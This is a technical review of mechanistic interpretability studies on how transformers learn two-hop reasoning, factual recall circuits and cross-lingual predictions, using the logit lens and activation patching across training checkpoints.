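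Two later studies trained similar models on data of the same design and tested the isolated facts in each position separately. They are Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Both found the same pattern:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
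| Paired | Paired | Learned long after memorisation |
| Isolated | Paired | Learned later still |
| Paired | Isolated | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Not learned |

Ye and colleagues describe three stages: memorising, generalising to new combinations of paired facts, and generalising to questions that start with an isolated fact. In the third stage, Zhang and colleagues' model reached over 80% accuracy on those questions. It still failed when the second fact was isolated, even though it could recall that fact on its own.

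### The bridge entity is readable early

At the first relation, the model has processed "Picasso, birth country" but not "capital", because no position can use later tokens. Its hidden states there are therefore identical to those for the single-fact question "Picasso, birth country", which the model is trained to answer with "Spain". Ye and colleagues point out that learning single facts directly shapes the state that a two-hop question would need. A model that memorises the single facts must be able to output the bridge entity, "Spain", at this position, whether or not it can answer two-hop questions.

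Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at successive checkpoints to 300 two-hop questions from the training set. The model answered these correctly throughout grokking, so the lens could show internal changes while the output stayed the same. The team recorded the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. At layer 5, the bridge entity already ranked high when the model had just fitted its training data, well before it generalised, and stayed high throughout grokking.

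Ye and colleagues measured how often they could recover the bridge entity from the hidden state at the same position and layer in each stage. They either applied the logit lens directly to that state or inserted it into another question and let the remaining layers process it.

| Method and source of the bridge entity | Memorising | New combinations of paired facts | Isolated first facts |
|---|---|---|---|
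| Logit lens, paired facts | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Logit lens, isolated facts | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Remaining layers, paired facts | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Remaining layers, isolated facts | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that readability does not explain when reasoning emerges. The results for paired facts support this well, since the lens could already recover 92.1% of the bridge entities when the model could barely answer a new question. The results for isolated facts are less clear. Ye and colleagues see no significant gap between the two kinds of fact in the second stage. That holds for the remaining-layers method (98.6% against 99.9%) but not for the logit lens (81.3% against 98.8%). The lens reading for isolated facts also rose to 99.8% by the stage when the model learned to use them.

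Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the first step ends and the second begins. In their final model, the bridge entity has a high probability by layer 5 at the first relation. At the second relation, the relation token itself starts with a high probability, which falls after layer 5 as the answer's probability rises. They therefore take layer 5 as the transition between the two steps.

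The main result comes from the final model, but Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis at two earlier checkpoints. At step 100,000, when the model was generalising to new combinations of paired facts, the pattern was the same. At step 3,000, when the model was still memorising, the answer already had a substantial probability, but the bridge entity was not yet clear. Two early checkpoints are too few to show when the bridge entity became clear.

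The reading at step 3,000 seems to conflict with the high early readings in the other two studies. The choice of measure may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues plotted probabilities, while Wang and colleagues used ranks, and a token can rank first with a modest probability. The training steps aren't directly comparable either, because the three studies used different batch sizes.

### When later layers start to use the bridge entity

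To test whether the prediction depended on the layer-5 state, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They replaced the first relation with one that led to a different answer and recorded the new layer-5 state at that position. They then inserted this state into the run on the original question and counted how often the top prediction changed.

The patch had very little effect at the start of grokking. Its effect then grew smoothly and became much stronger, although the bridge entity had been readable all along. The model had apparently been recalling memorised answers by another route, and only gradually learned to answer from the bridge entity. Over the same period, the lens reading did change at the second relation's position, where the relation token became more readable at layer 5. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the upper layers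 were learning to perform the second step.

A change in the answer shows that the prediction depends on the patched state, but not that the state represents the bridge entity. Ye and colleagues designed a stricter test. For example, the state after "Picasso, birth country" could be inserted at the same position in "Shakespeare, birth country, capital", where the unpatched answer is "London". The patch succeeds only if the model now answers "Madrid", which requires it to combine Spain from the first question with "capital" from the second.

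While the model was memorising, this almost never worked at any layer or position. Later in training, it worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers. Success requires one particular entity out of 2,000, so these results are strong evidence that the state had come to represent a bridge entity that other questions could use.

Zhang and colleagues kept the bridge entity the same and changed the fact it came from. In the running example, they would take the layer-5 state for Spain from "Cervantes, birth country" and insert it into the question about Picasso. The answer should still be "Madrid" if the later layers treat the two states alike. The success rate was low early in training, then rose together with accuracy on new combinations of paired facts. When the states came from isolated facts, it rose later, together with accuracy on questions that start with an isolated fact. Replacing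 the state with random noise reduced accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring that position.

Patching can also miss a bridge entity that a model has started to use. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a model on four-step questions and patched it every 1,000 training steps. The effects of the first three bridge entities appeared in different layers but at about the same time, around training step 17,000. They measured each effect as the drop in the correct answer's probability on held-out questions. If that probability is 0.01, no patch can lower it by more than 0.01, so a large effect can't appear before the model can answer the questions.

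Ye and colleagues' test has a similar limitation, because it can't succeed until the model can perform the second step. Patching and accuracy therefore agree partly because of how the tests work. Wang and colleagues avoided this limitation by patching training questions, which the model answered correctly from the start. But the model could answer those questions from memory, so a weak effect there doesn't rule out a second route through the bridge entity.

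### Why a readable state may not be reusable

Two states can give the same token the same logit and still differ greatly as inputs to later layers. Suppose the unembedding row for "Spain" is (1, 0), and the states for Spain from two different facts are (3, 5) and (3, −5). Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives "Spain" a logit of 3 for both. The cosine similarity between the states is −0.47, so a later layer that has learned to answer from one may fail on the other. If training changes them to (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), the lens readings stay the same but the similarity rises to 0.95.

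Ye and colleagues found that states for the same bridge entity became more alike. For each entity, they averaged the layer-5 states from paired facts and measured how closely individual states matched this average. The similarity rose along with accuracy on new combinations of paired facts. States from isolated facts moved towards the same average later, as the model learned to answer questions that began with those facts. This clustering tracked success much better than readability did.

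Clustering alone is not enough, though. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same task, the states from paired facts clustered early but accuracy on new combinations rose only gradually. The same happened when the small model learned three-step questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary but that the model must also learn the second step. Their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that clustering is necessary. Zhang and colleagues' swaps between facts with the same bridge entity are more direct evidence that similar states help, because they test whether the later layers can use one state in place of another.

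The models also fail when the second fact is isolated, because they have to learn the second step separately. Wang and colleagues found that on questions made from two isolated facts, layer 5 encoded the bridge entity as usual, yet accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights. The lower layers learn "Spain, capital" as a single fact, but if "Spain" only becomes available at layer 5, the upper layers have to store that fact too. Nothing in training leads them to store a fact that never appears as a second step.

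Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 made little difference, so most of the computation had already happened in the lower layers. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect. This confirms that the second step takes place after layer 5, which the logit lens could only suggest. They also found that a single matrix could convert the layer-5 state into the final state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. They did not report either test across checkpoints.

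A training experiment provides further support. Zhang and colleagues fed the input vectors for all the single facts directly into the fifth layer, so that the upper half of the network had to learn them too. Accuracy on questions with a paired first fact and an isolated second fact went from almost zero to nearly 100%. (The extra training also did harm: accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact and a paired second fact fell from over 80% to about 6%.)

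Sharing weights between a model's lower and upper halves is another way to give both halves the same facts. Wang and colleagues found that it helped models generalise to questions with isolated second facts, as did Zhang and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's layer-5 state and its layer-1 state as an input token was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 with shared weights.

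Pretrained models can have a similar mismatch. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning on a changed fact, could state the new fact but still used the old entity when answering a two-hop question. At layer 24, the state for the bridge entity was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. Testing the models only on the changed fact would not have revealed this.

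### A mechanism worked out in full

The models above store their facts in their weights, which makes the full computation hard to trace. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, 2025) instead put the facts in the prompt and trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt contains five chains of the form A→B, B→C, mixed together. The last token repeats the start of one chain, and the model has to predict that chain's end. The tokens change roles from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise the answers.

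For the first 400 or so steps, the model learned to spread its prediction about equally over the five end tokens, which gave it at most a one in five chance of being right. At around step 800, its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Skipping all the multi-layer perceptrons made almost no difference at any stage, so attention accounts for both behaviours.

In both stages, the first layer copies the first token of each pair to the position of the second. While the model is still guessing, the second layer also copies all earlier first tokens to each of these second-token positions. In the third layer, the final position attends equally to all the second-token positions. Each one raises the logit of its own token and lowers the logits of the first tokens copied to it. These effects cancel for a bridge token such as B, which appears once as a first token and once as a second, but the logit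 of an end token such as C stays high because it appears only as a second token. The model can therefore identify the end tokens but not which chain the question is about.

Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the value vectors of the end tokens in layer 3. A value vector is what an attention head copies from a position when it attends there. The table shows the logits this vector gives to the end token itself and to bridge tokens that come before or after it:

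| Training step | End token itself | Earlier bridge tokens | Later bridge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 7.14 | −1.55 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 11.50 | −4.80 | −0.05 |

By step 400, the end token's logit had reached 62% of its value at step 2,000, although the model was still guessing. Most of the increase therefore came before the model could answer correctly. The lens reading also reflected a mechanism that could never identify the right chain.

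The successful mechanism depends on where the model attends. In the second layer, the final position attends to the second token whose stored partner matches the question, and copies that bridge token. In the third layer, it uses the bridge token to find the matching end token. A lens reading of a value vector can't reveal a change in attention, because it only shows what the vector would contribute if the final position attended to it.

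To study why the change is sudden, Guo and colleagues reduced this mechanism to three parameters. Here α controls the copying in the first layer, β the search for the bridge token and γ the search for the end token. Writing s(x, M) for eˣ / (eˣ + M), an approximation to softmax with M competing items, the strengths of the three steps are

w₁ = s(α, N)

w₂ = s(βw₁, 2N)

w₃ = s(γw₁w₂, 2N)

and the loss is −log s(30w₃, V), where N is the prompt length and V is the vocabulary size. Each step depends on the ones before it. With all three parameters at zero and N = 23, w₁ is 0.042 and w₂ is 0.021. Increasing γ by 1 then adds only 0.0009 to the exponent in w₃, so training has almost no incentive to improve the last step until the first two start to work.

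In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then fell abruptly as all three parameters rose together. The simplified model can't guess, so there was no early improvement from guessing. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the successful mechanism caused the sudden jump in the transformer. The simulation shows that the mechanism is enough to produce such a jump, but showing that it caused the one in the transformer would require blocking the mechanism during training.

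The mechanism works for any number of chains, so a model that learns it from prompts with two chains should be able to handle more. This prediction held for a larger model, Llama2-7B. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, it answered correctly with high probability on prompts with up to five chains.

### What determines the order

In the models that learn both single facts and two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the later layers start to use it. They start to use it over the same period as the model learns to answer new questions. The early readability probably comes from the single-fact training, which requires the model to output the bridge entity at that same position. When training does not require this, the order can be different.

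Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. The model learned each age from a single fact in which the entity came before the attribute, but in the comparison questions the attribute came first. It was therefore never trained to predict an age at the position where it had to use one for the comparison. At that position, the ages became readable at layer 5 only gradually, during grokking. In another experiment, each entity's name had two tokens, and for single facts the model had to predict only the first token at the first relation. A probe for the second token improved during grokking and was perfect by the end. In both experiments, readability rose along with the ability to generalise.

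Ye and colleagues tested the role of single facts more directly. When they removed the single-fact versions of some paired facts but kept the two-hop questions that used them, the model learned to answer the missing single facts at the same time as it generalised to new combinations. When they removed the single-fact versions of all the paired facts, the model answered some of them correctly at first, then lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy continued to rise. The bridge entity therefore became less readable from the model's output as two-hop reasoning improved, but this test doesn't show whether it also became less readable at layer 5.

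A model may also answer correctly without a readable bridge entity. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models that reuse the same weights across layers. On questions that used isolated facts, the logit lens began to find the bridge entity consistently in one model between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, but the model's answers became reliable only after a million steps. Another model was trained on extra questions that used the isolated facts only as second steps. Its accuracy showed the usual delayed rise, but the lens did not find a bridge entity when the model answered correctly.

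After fine-tuning on new facts, the first model could combine them with old ones when the new fact came first. The second model memorised the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. This suggests that the two models worked differently, and that the lens didn't just miss the bridge entity in the second model. Patching would test this more directly.

Models can also answer new two-hop questions without retrieving the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained a one-layer model whose logits are the sum of a contribution from each input token. They trained it on single facts and on examples that required it to repeat each bridge entity. The contribution from "Spain" then favoured both "Spain" and "Madrid", and some of the preference for "Madrid" carried over to "Picasso" during training.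 The model could therefore get from Picasso to Madrid without first retrieving Spain.

A rise in the bridge entity's lens reading is therefore poor evidence of when a model learned to reason in two steps. The model may only have memorised single facts, and it can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. Patching the bridge entity from one question into another is a much better test, because it shows whether the later layers can combine that entity with a new second step.

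## How facts become retrievable during training

The two-hop models learned facts written as a few bare tokens. In ordinary text, recalling even a single fact takes several steps, because the model predicts the answer at a later position than the subject's name. After "Beats Music is owned by", for example, it has to predict "Apple" at "by", three words after the name.

### Recall in trained models

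Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied these steps in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They stopped the last position from attending to the subject in several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

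Geva and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about that subject. Most of this information came from the early multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). They therefore describe recall as enrichment followed by extraction. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to its hidden state, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position, and attention heads in later layers then extract the matching fact.

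The roles are less clearly divided in some cases. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Small (layers numbered 0 to 11) recalls capital cities. At the last position, the country appears in the logit lens at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. They argue that attention heads mostly deliver the country's name and a late MLP then turns "France" into "Paris", which would mean that the late layers store part of the fact.

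Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that LLaMA 3.1 8B could usually still answer correctly when they stopped processing the subject after about layer 5 of 32. But in 80% of cases, they could also get the right answer by sending the subject through a different set of layers, ending at layer 14 on average. They don't know whether the model uses these alternatives when nobody intervenes.

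### Tracing a circuit through training

A circuit is a part of a network that can do a particular task almost as well as the whole. To find one, researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes if the second reads what the first adds to the residual stream.

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed such circuits while four pretrained models learned new facts. They wrote 133,408 short biographies of 50,000 people, about 10 million tokens in all. Each biography gives a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. All of these facts are invented, although a fifth of the people have the names of real celebrities.

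To score an edge, Ou and colleagues compared a prompt such as "Liora Shane Driscoll works for the company of" with the same prompt about someone else. They could have tested each edge directly by replacing its value with the one from the other prompt and measuring how far the correct employer's lead over the other person's employer fell. But even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so they estimated the effect instead. They multiplied the change in the first node's output by the rate at which the lead changes with the second node's input. That rate varies with the input, so they averaged it over five points between the two prompts. If the output changes by 2 and the average rate is 0.3, the edge scores 0.6.

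They kept the edges with the largest scores, enough for the circuit to reach 70% of the full model's performance. Then they ran the circuit alone on other prompts and calculated Hit@10, the share of prompts for which the first token of the correct answer is among the ten most likely tokens.

This measure is lenient. Five cities in the data begin with "San", so "San" can count as correct for San Diego even if the model would have continued with "Francisco". A model that has learned only that the answer is a city can also score above zero. If it gave equal probability to 200 possible first tokens, its top ten would include the right one 5% of the time.

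### Formation and optimisation

Hit@10 rose during training until it approached its ceiling. It was consistently higher for facts about celebrities than for facts about invented people, and the full models showed the same difference. Since all the facts were new, the advantage probably comes from the familiar names, which the early layers may already combine into a distinctive hidden state. Partial knowledge of the fact itself can also help. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical terms and their code numbers and found that such knowledge was the best predictor of fast learning.

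Circuits also performed worse on facts about people who appeared rarely. But a circuit found with rare facts did about as well on common facts as one found with common facts. The model seems to use much the same circuit for both, so performance is probably worse on rare people because the model has stored them less well.

Ou and colleagues measured how concentrated each circuit was by calculating the entropy of its edge scores, using each edge's share of the total score in place of a token's probability. Entropy falls when a few edges come to dominate. It fell quickly at first, then more slowly after a turning point:

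| Model | Edges kept | Epochs of training | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8,000 of 32,491 | 25 | Epoch 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20,000 of 231,877 | 15 | Epoch 4 |
| TinyLlama | 50,000 of 742,996 | 10 | Epoch 1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 50,000 of 886,597 | 7 | Epoch 1 |

An epoch is one pass over the training text. They call the first phase formation, when the circuit takes shape, and the second optimisation, when the same circuit improves. The circuit's overlap with its final version also grew more slowly after the turning point. However, a bend in a curve is weak evidence of two distinct phases, because many quantities change quickly at first and then level off.

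A further experiment on GPT-2 Small gives more support. Ou and colleagues took the circuit layouts from four checkpoints: the first, the last, and those just before and just after the turning point. They then tested each layout with the weights from every checkpoint. None of the layouts improved during formation, and all of them improved afterwards. The two later layouts ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. (This is a relative difference, so if the earlier layouts scored 0.50, the later ones would score 0.77.)

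Some of this advantage is unsurprising because the model had learned none of the facts at the first checkpoint, so the edge scores could hardly identify the edges that would later carry them. Comparing the layouts just before and just after the turning point is more informative, but the 54% figure averages that comparison with the others.

*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Large. As the model learned about invented concepts, several measures of its circuits' structure rose sharply for about 1.5 epochs and stabilised after about five.

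Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found much less stability. They trained LLaMA 3.2 1B on updated Wikipedia articles and used the same scoring method. The circuit's overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply after the first epoch and kept falling, while Hit@10 went up and down.

The overlap results are compatible. Ou and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one, while Mousavi and colleagues compared it with the first, and a circuit that moves steadily from one layout to another becomes more like the final one and less like the first. The unstable Hit@10 is a real disagreement, possibly because Mousavi and colleagues updated only some of the attention matrices. This left the MLPs, which supply most of the enrichment in Geva and colleagues' account, unable to change.

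### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

These experiments all used models that could already recall facts. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traces how recall develops, using 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-7B, spaced 5,000 steps apart, and the final model. The study used 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director.

For each token in a sentence, researchers worked backwards from the output and kept only the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified each attention head by how widely it contributed. General heads contribute to many tokens across all the sentences, while more specialised heads contribute to the answers for one relation or a single fact.

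| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one relation's answers | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one fact's answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general heads and develops specialised ones later. Individual heads often changed roles, especially in the early and late layers. Heads specific to one fact changed the most, with an overlap of only 0.2 between the final model and the checkpoint before it.

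That figure probably overstates how much these heads change. The model processed nearly 1.9 trillion tokens between the earlier checkpoint, at step 200,000, and the final one, at step 651,581. The fact-specific category is also easier to enter. A general head must contribute to more than 10% of all tokens, averaged over 160 facts, whereas a fact-specific head may need to contribute to only one answer token. A small change in one contribution can therefore move a head into or out of the fact-specific category.

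The MLPs looked much more stable than the attention heads. All 32 contributed throughout, and most kept a general role. Many shifted towards the answers for particular relations at around 35,000 to 40,000 steps, when accuracy passed 80%. But Hakimi and colleagues counted each layer's MLP as one component and used a stricter threshold for MLPs than for heads. They acknowledge that both choices make an MLP more likely to look general. The individual neurons in an MLP could store thousands of new facts without changing how the MLP is classified.

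Some types of fact became retrievable much earlier than others. Accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 for a group of mostly geographical facts, but not until step 70,000 for facts whose answer is a person's name. The heads in layers 10 to 18 also changed roles more often for facts about people.

Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because there are so many to choose from, but frequency could explain the delay just as well. By their counts, the subjects and answers in the geographical group appear about 92,000 times each in a large text collection, compared with 2,000 times for the other group.

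In both groups, the correct answer tended to enter the top ten well before it ranked first. For official languages, it was in the top ten for every country at step 5,000, but did not rank first for every country until step 20,000. This could happen if the model learns what kind of answer to give before it learns which one is right.

### Whether extraction develops first

Ou and colleagues argue that the deeper layers first learn to extract facts, and that the lower layers then learn to enrich the subject. Their main evidence is a classification of attention heads. For each head, they divided its effect on the logits through the subject's tokens by its effect through the relation's tokens. They called the head a mover head if this ratio was above 10 and a relation head if it was below 0.1.

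During formation, the proportion of mover heads in GPT-2 Small and Medium rose from almost zero, while the proportion of relation heads fell. Both changes were mainly in the middle and deeper layers, and the circuits' edges also shifted towards those layers. After the turning point these proportions levelled off, but Hit@10 kept rising. Ou and colleagues infer that the lower layers were now improving their representations of the subjects.

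They didn't measure that enrichment directly, and a head's category can change even if its weights don't. Suppose a head copies information from both the subject and the relation. Early in training, the subject's state contains no information about the employer, so the head adds 0.05 to the correct employer's logit through the subject and 1 through the relation. The ratio of subject to relation contributions is 0.05, which makes it a relation head. Later, the lower layers have learned to store the employer in the subject's state, and the same head adds 12 through the subject and still 1 through the relation. The ratio is now 12, so it counts as a mover head. Enrichment caused this change, because the head already had the mechanism for extracting the employer.

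*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads in models that have finished training. These heads raise the logits of many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. After "works for the company of", for example, they would promote companies in general. Such heads help explain how a model can rank a correct answer near the top before it has learned the fact.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *How do language models learn facts?* that extraction develops first. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented biographies. Its loss on the facts fell quickly to the level expected from predicting answers by their overall frequency, without any information about individuals. The loss stayed there for a while, then fell again as the model learned about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion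 to the number of people in the biographies.

To find out what was developing during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved attention patterns from different points in one model's training. They then trained a new model that used one of these saved sets instead of its own patterns. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. In the original model, attention from the answer's position to the person's name also grew during the plateau.

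How quickly a model learns a fact may depend on how the error signal travels during training. When the model predicts the wrong employer, the error signal reaches the hidden states at the person's name through attention. If the answer's position barely attends to the name, the MLPs at the name receive little useful signal. Once that attention is in place, they can store the fact much more quickly.

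The experiment shows that the right attention patterns speed up the learning of facts. It replaced attention in every layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extraction heads. It also used a model trained from scratch, whereas GPT-2 could already extract facts before Ou and colleagues trained it further. GPT-2 may therefore have had to adapt its extraction mechanism to the new sentences instead of building one.

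### What the logit lens grid can distinguish

Ou and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each checkpoint. They tracked the rank and probability of the answer's first token at the last position of the prompt, in every layer of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama. During formation, the answer ranked far from the top and had a low probability in the middle and deeper layers. Around the turning point, it began to stand out in the middle-to-later layers, before the final output. They interpret this as a sign that extraction was now working while enrichment continued.

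The same readings could appear if enrichment had developed first. Suppose the correct employer's lead in the deeper layers is 10 × x × e, where x is the strength of extraction and e is the strength of enrichment, each between 0 and 1.

| Stage | Extraction first (x, e) | Lead | Enrichment first (x, e) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| End | 1, 1 | 10 | 1, 1 | 10 |

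The lead is the same at every stage in both histories because a product stays at zero until both factors are above zero. The lower layers also show nothing at the last position in either history, because the fact stays at the subject's position until the deeper layers retrieve it. So even if learning proceeded from deep layers to shallow ones, the prediction in this grid would appear in the deeper layers and stay there.

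A late MLP could also learn to convert the person's name into the name of their employer, as Lv and colleagues describe for capitals. The answer would then still appear in the deeper layers, even if the employer had not been added to the subject's state.

The correct employer's rank can also improve just because training raises the logits of all the companies in the biographies. Comparing the correct employer with others from the same list would show this.

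Applying the lens at the last token of the person's name would help distinguish the first two histories. If enrichment came first, the employer might become readable at that token before it became readable at the prompt's last position. Failing to find the employer at the name would be less informative, because the logit lens can miss information that later layers use.

Activation patching could test extraction separately. At a checkpoint before the new facts are retrievable, a researcher could choose a real person whose employer the model still names correctly, and copy the hidden state at the end of that person's name into a prompt about an invented person. If the model then named the real person's employer, extraction would already work for that prompt, and the missing step would probably be enrichment.

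The prompts should also cover more than one format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Olmo 3 7B often learned a fact in one format, such as completing a sentence, without being able to use it in another, such as multiple choice. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases tested, when the model had learned the fact in one format and could handle the second format, it still could not give the fact in the second. Ou and colleagues used one sentence template per relation to find their circuits, so their turning points may not apply to other ways of asking for the same facts.

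## English and Chinese predictions in OLMo 2 during further training

If a Chinese prompt describes a flower without naming it, the correct next word is 花, but the logit lens may rank the English word "flower" first at an earlier layer. When an English-language model trains further on Chinese text, the Chinese word has to rank above the English one at some layer. Comparing checkpoints can show at which layer and at what point in training this happens, but how to interpret the change depends on why the English word ranked first.

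### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese (still 2.6 billion tokens). They used three kinds of prompt. Translation prompts gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word to translate. Repetition prompts gave a Chinese word for the model to repeat. Cloze prompts gave two solved examples, then a Chinese description of something with its name blanked out.

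The experiment used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. At each layer, it compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent by applying the logit lens at the end of the prompt.

On translation and cloze prompts, English led first and Chinese took over near the end in all three sizes of Llama 2. In the largest, which has 80 layers, the translation prompts gave this pattern:

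| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is about 15 bits, so the readings in the first half of the network are close to uniform.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Llama 2's middle layers represent a language-independent concept that lies closer to the English token than to the Chinese one. The alternative is that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English, finds the answer and translates it back.

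Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the output language, with positive values for Chinese. The unembedding rows are (1, −0.5) for "flower" and (0.7, 1) for 花. A middle-layer state of (3, 0) represents the concept but no output language. Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives "flower" a logit of 3 and 花 a logit of 2.1. If later layers add (0, 2), the logits become 2 and 4.1, so the top prediction changes from English to Chinese even though the model never translated an English word.

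As evidence, they measured how closely the hidden states align with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows align with one another. In the largest model, this figure stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Much of a middle-layer state therefore has little effect on the immediate prediction. This fits the concept interpretation but doesn't rule out translation, because a state that contained the English word along with a lot of context would also score low.

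Some of the apparent preference for English may also come from which tokens are in the vocabulary. Only 13% of the Russian words in the study, 43% of the German ones and 55% of the French ones were single tokens. The English lead was weaker where a language had its own tokens, and on the Chinese repetition prompts, Chinese rose alongside English.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its learned correction could turn an English prediction into the Chinese answer and hide the effect they were looking for.

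### Further training on Japanese

In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Zhong, Cheng and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Swallow, a version trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. On Japanese prompts, Llama 2's middle layers favoured English, while Swallow's gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese. Swallow's middle layers also gave some probability to Japanese words when the answer had to be in French or Chinese. This suggests that further training changed which languages the model favours by default as well as improving its Japanese.

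But Swallow also has a larger vocabulary, with 43,176 tokens instead of 32,000. Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a Japanese word that needs fewer tokens in Swallow could score higher for that reason alone. They also compared only finished models, so their results don't show how the change developed.

### Two ways of adding Chinese to OLMo 2

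Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) followed a similar change across checkpoints in *OPENSEAL*. They started with OLMo 2 7B after 4 trillion tokens of general pretraining and trained two versions on 34.7 billion more tokens, or about 8,300 steps. For both versions, they took a quarter of the new text from OLMo 2's mostly English second-stage data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

The rest differed. The parallel model trained on English sentences paired with their translations into one of ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese. The multilingual model trained on ordinary text in the same ten languages, with no translations. The researchers then applied the logit lens to Chinese cloze prompts at successive checkpoints of both:

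| Layer (of 32) | Parallel model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | No meaningful probability for either language | Same |
| 20 | Weak, unstable lean towards English | Same |
| 24 | English clearly ahead across checkpoints | Same |
| About 30 | Chinese rises gradually and passes English only late in training | Chinese rises earlier and abruptly, while English falls |
| 30 and 31 | Higher English probability | Lower English probability |

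Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the parallel model "thinks" more in English. They suggest that this may reflect better transfer between languages and help explain its better results. The Chinese scores do show that an earlier rise at layer 30 didn't make the multilingual model better at Chinese overall:

| Test in Chinese | Parallel model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 45.86 | 30.90 |
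| Translation into English (BLEU) | 30.06 | 21.76 |
| Choosing a cause or effect | 68.80% | 66.20% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 59.30% | 53.70% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 34.65% | 37.11% |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation and has a maximum of 100. The multilingual model did better only on the last test, where guessing would score 33%.

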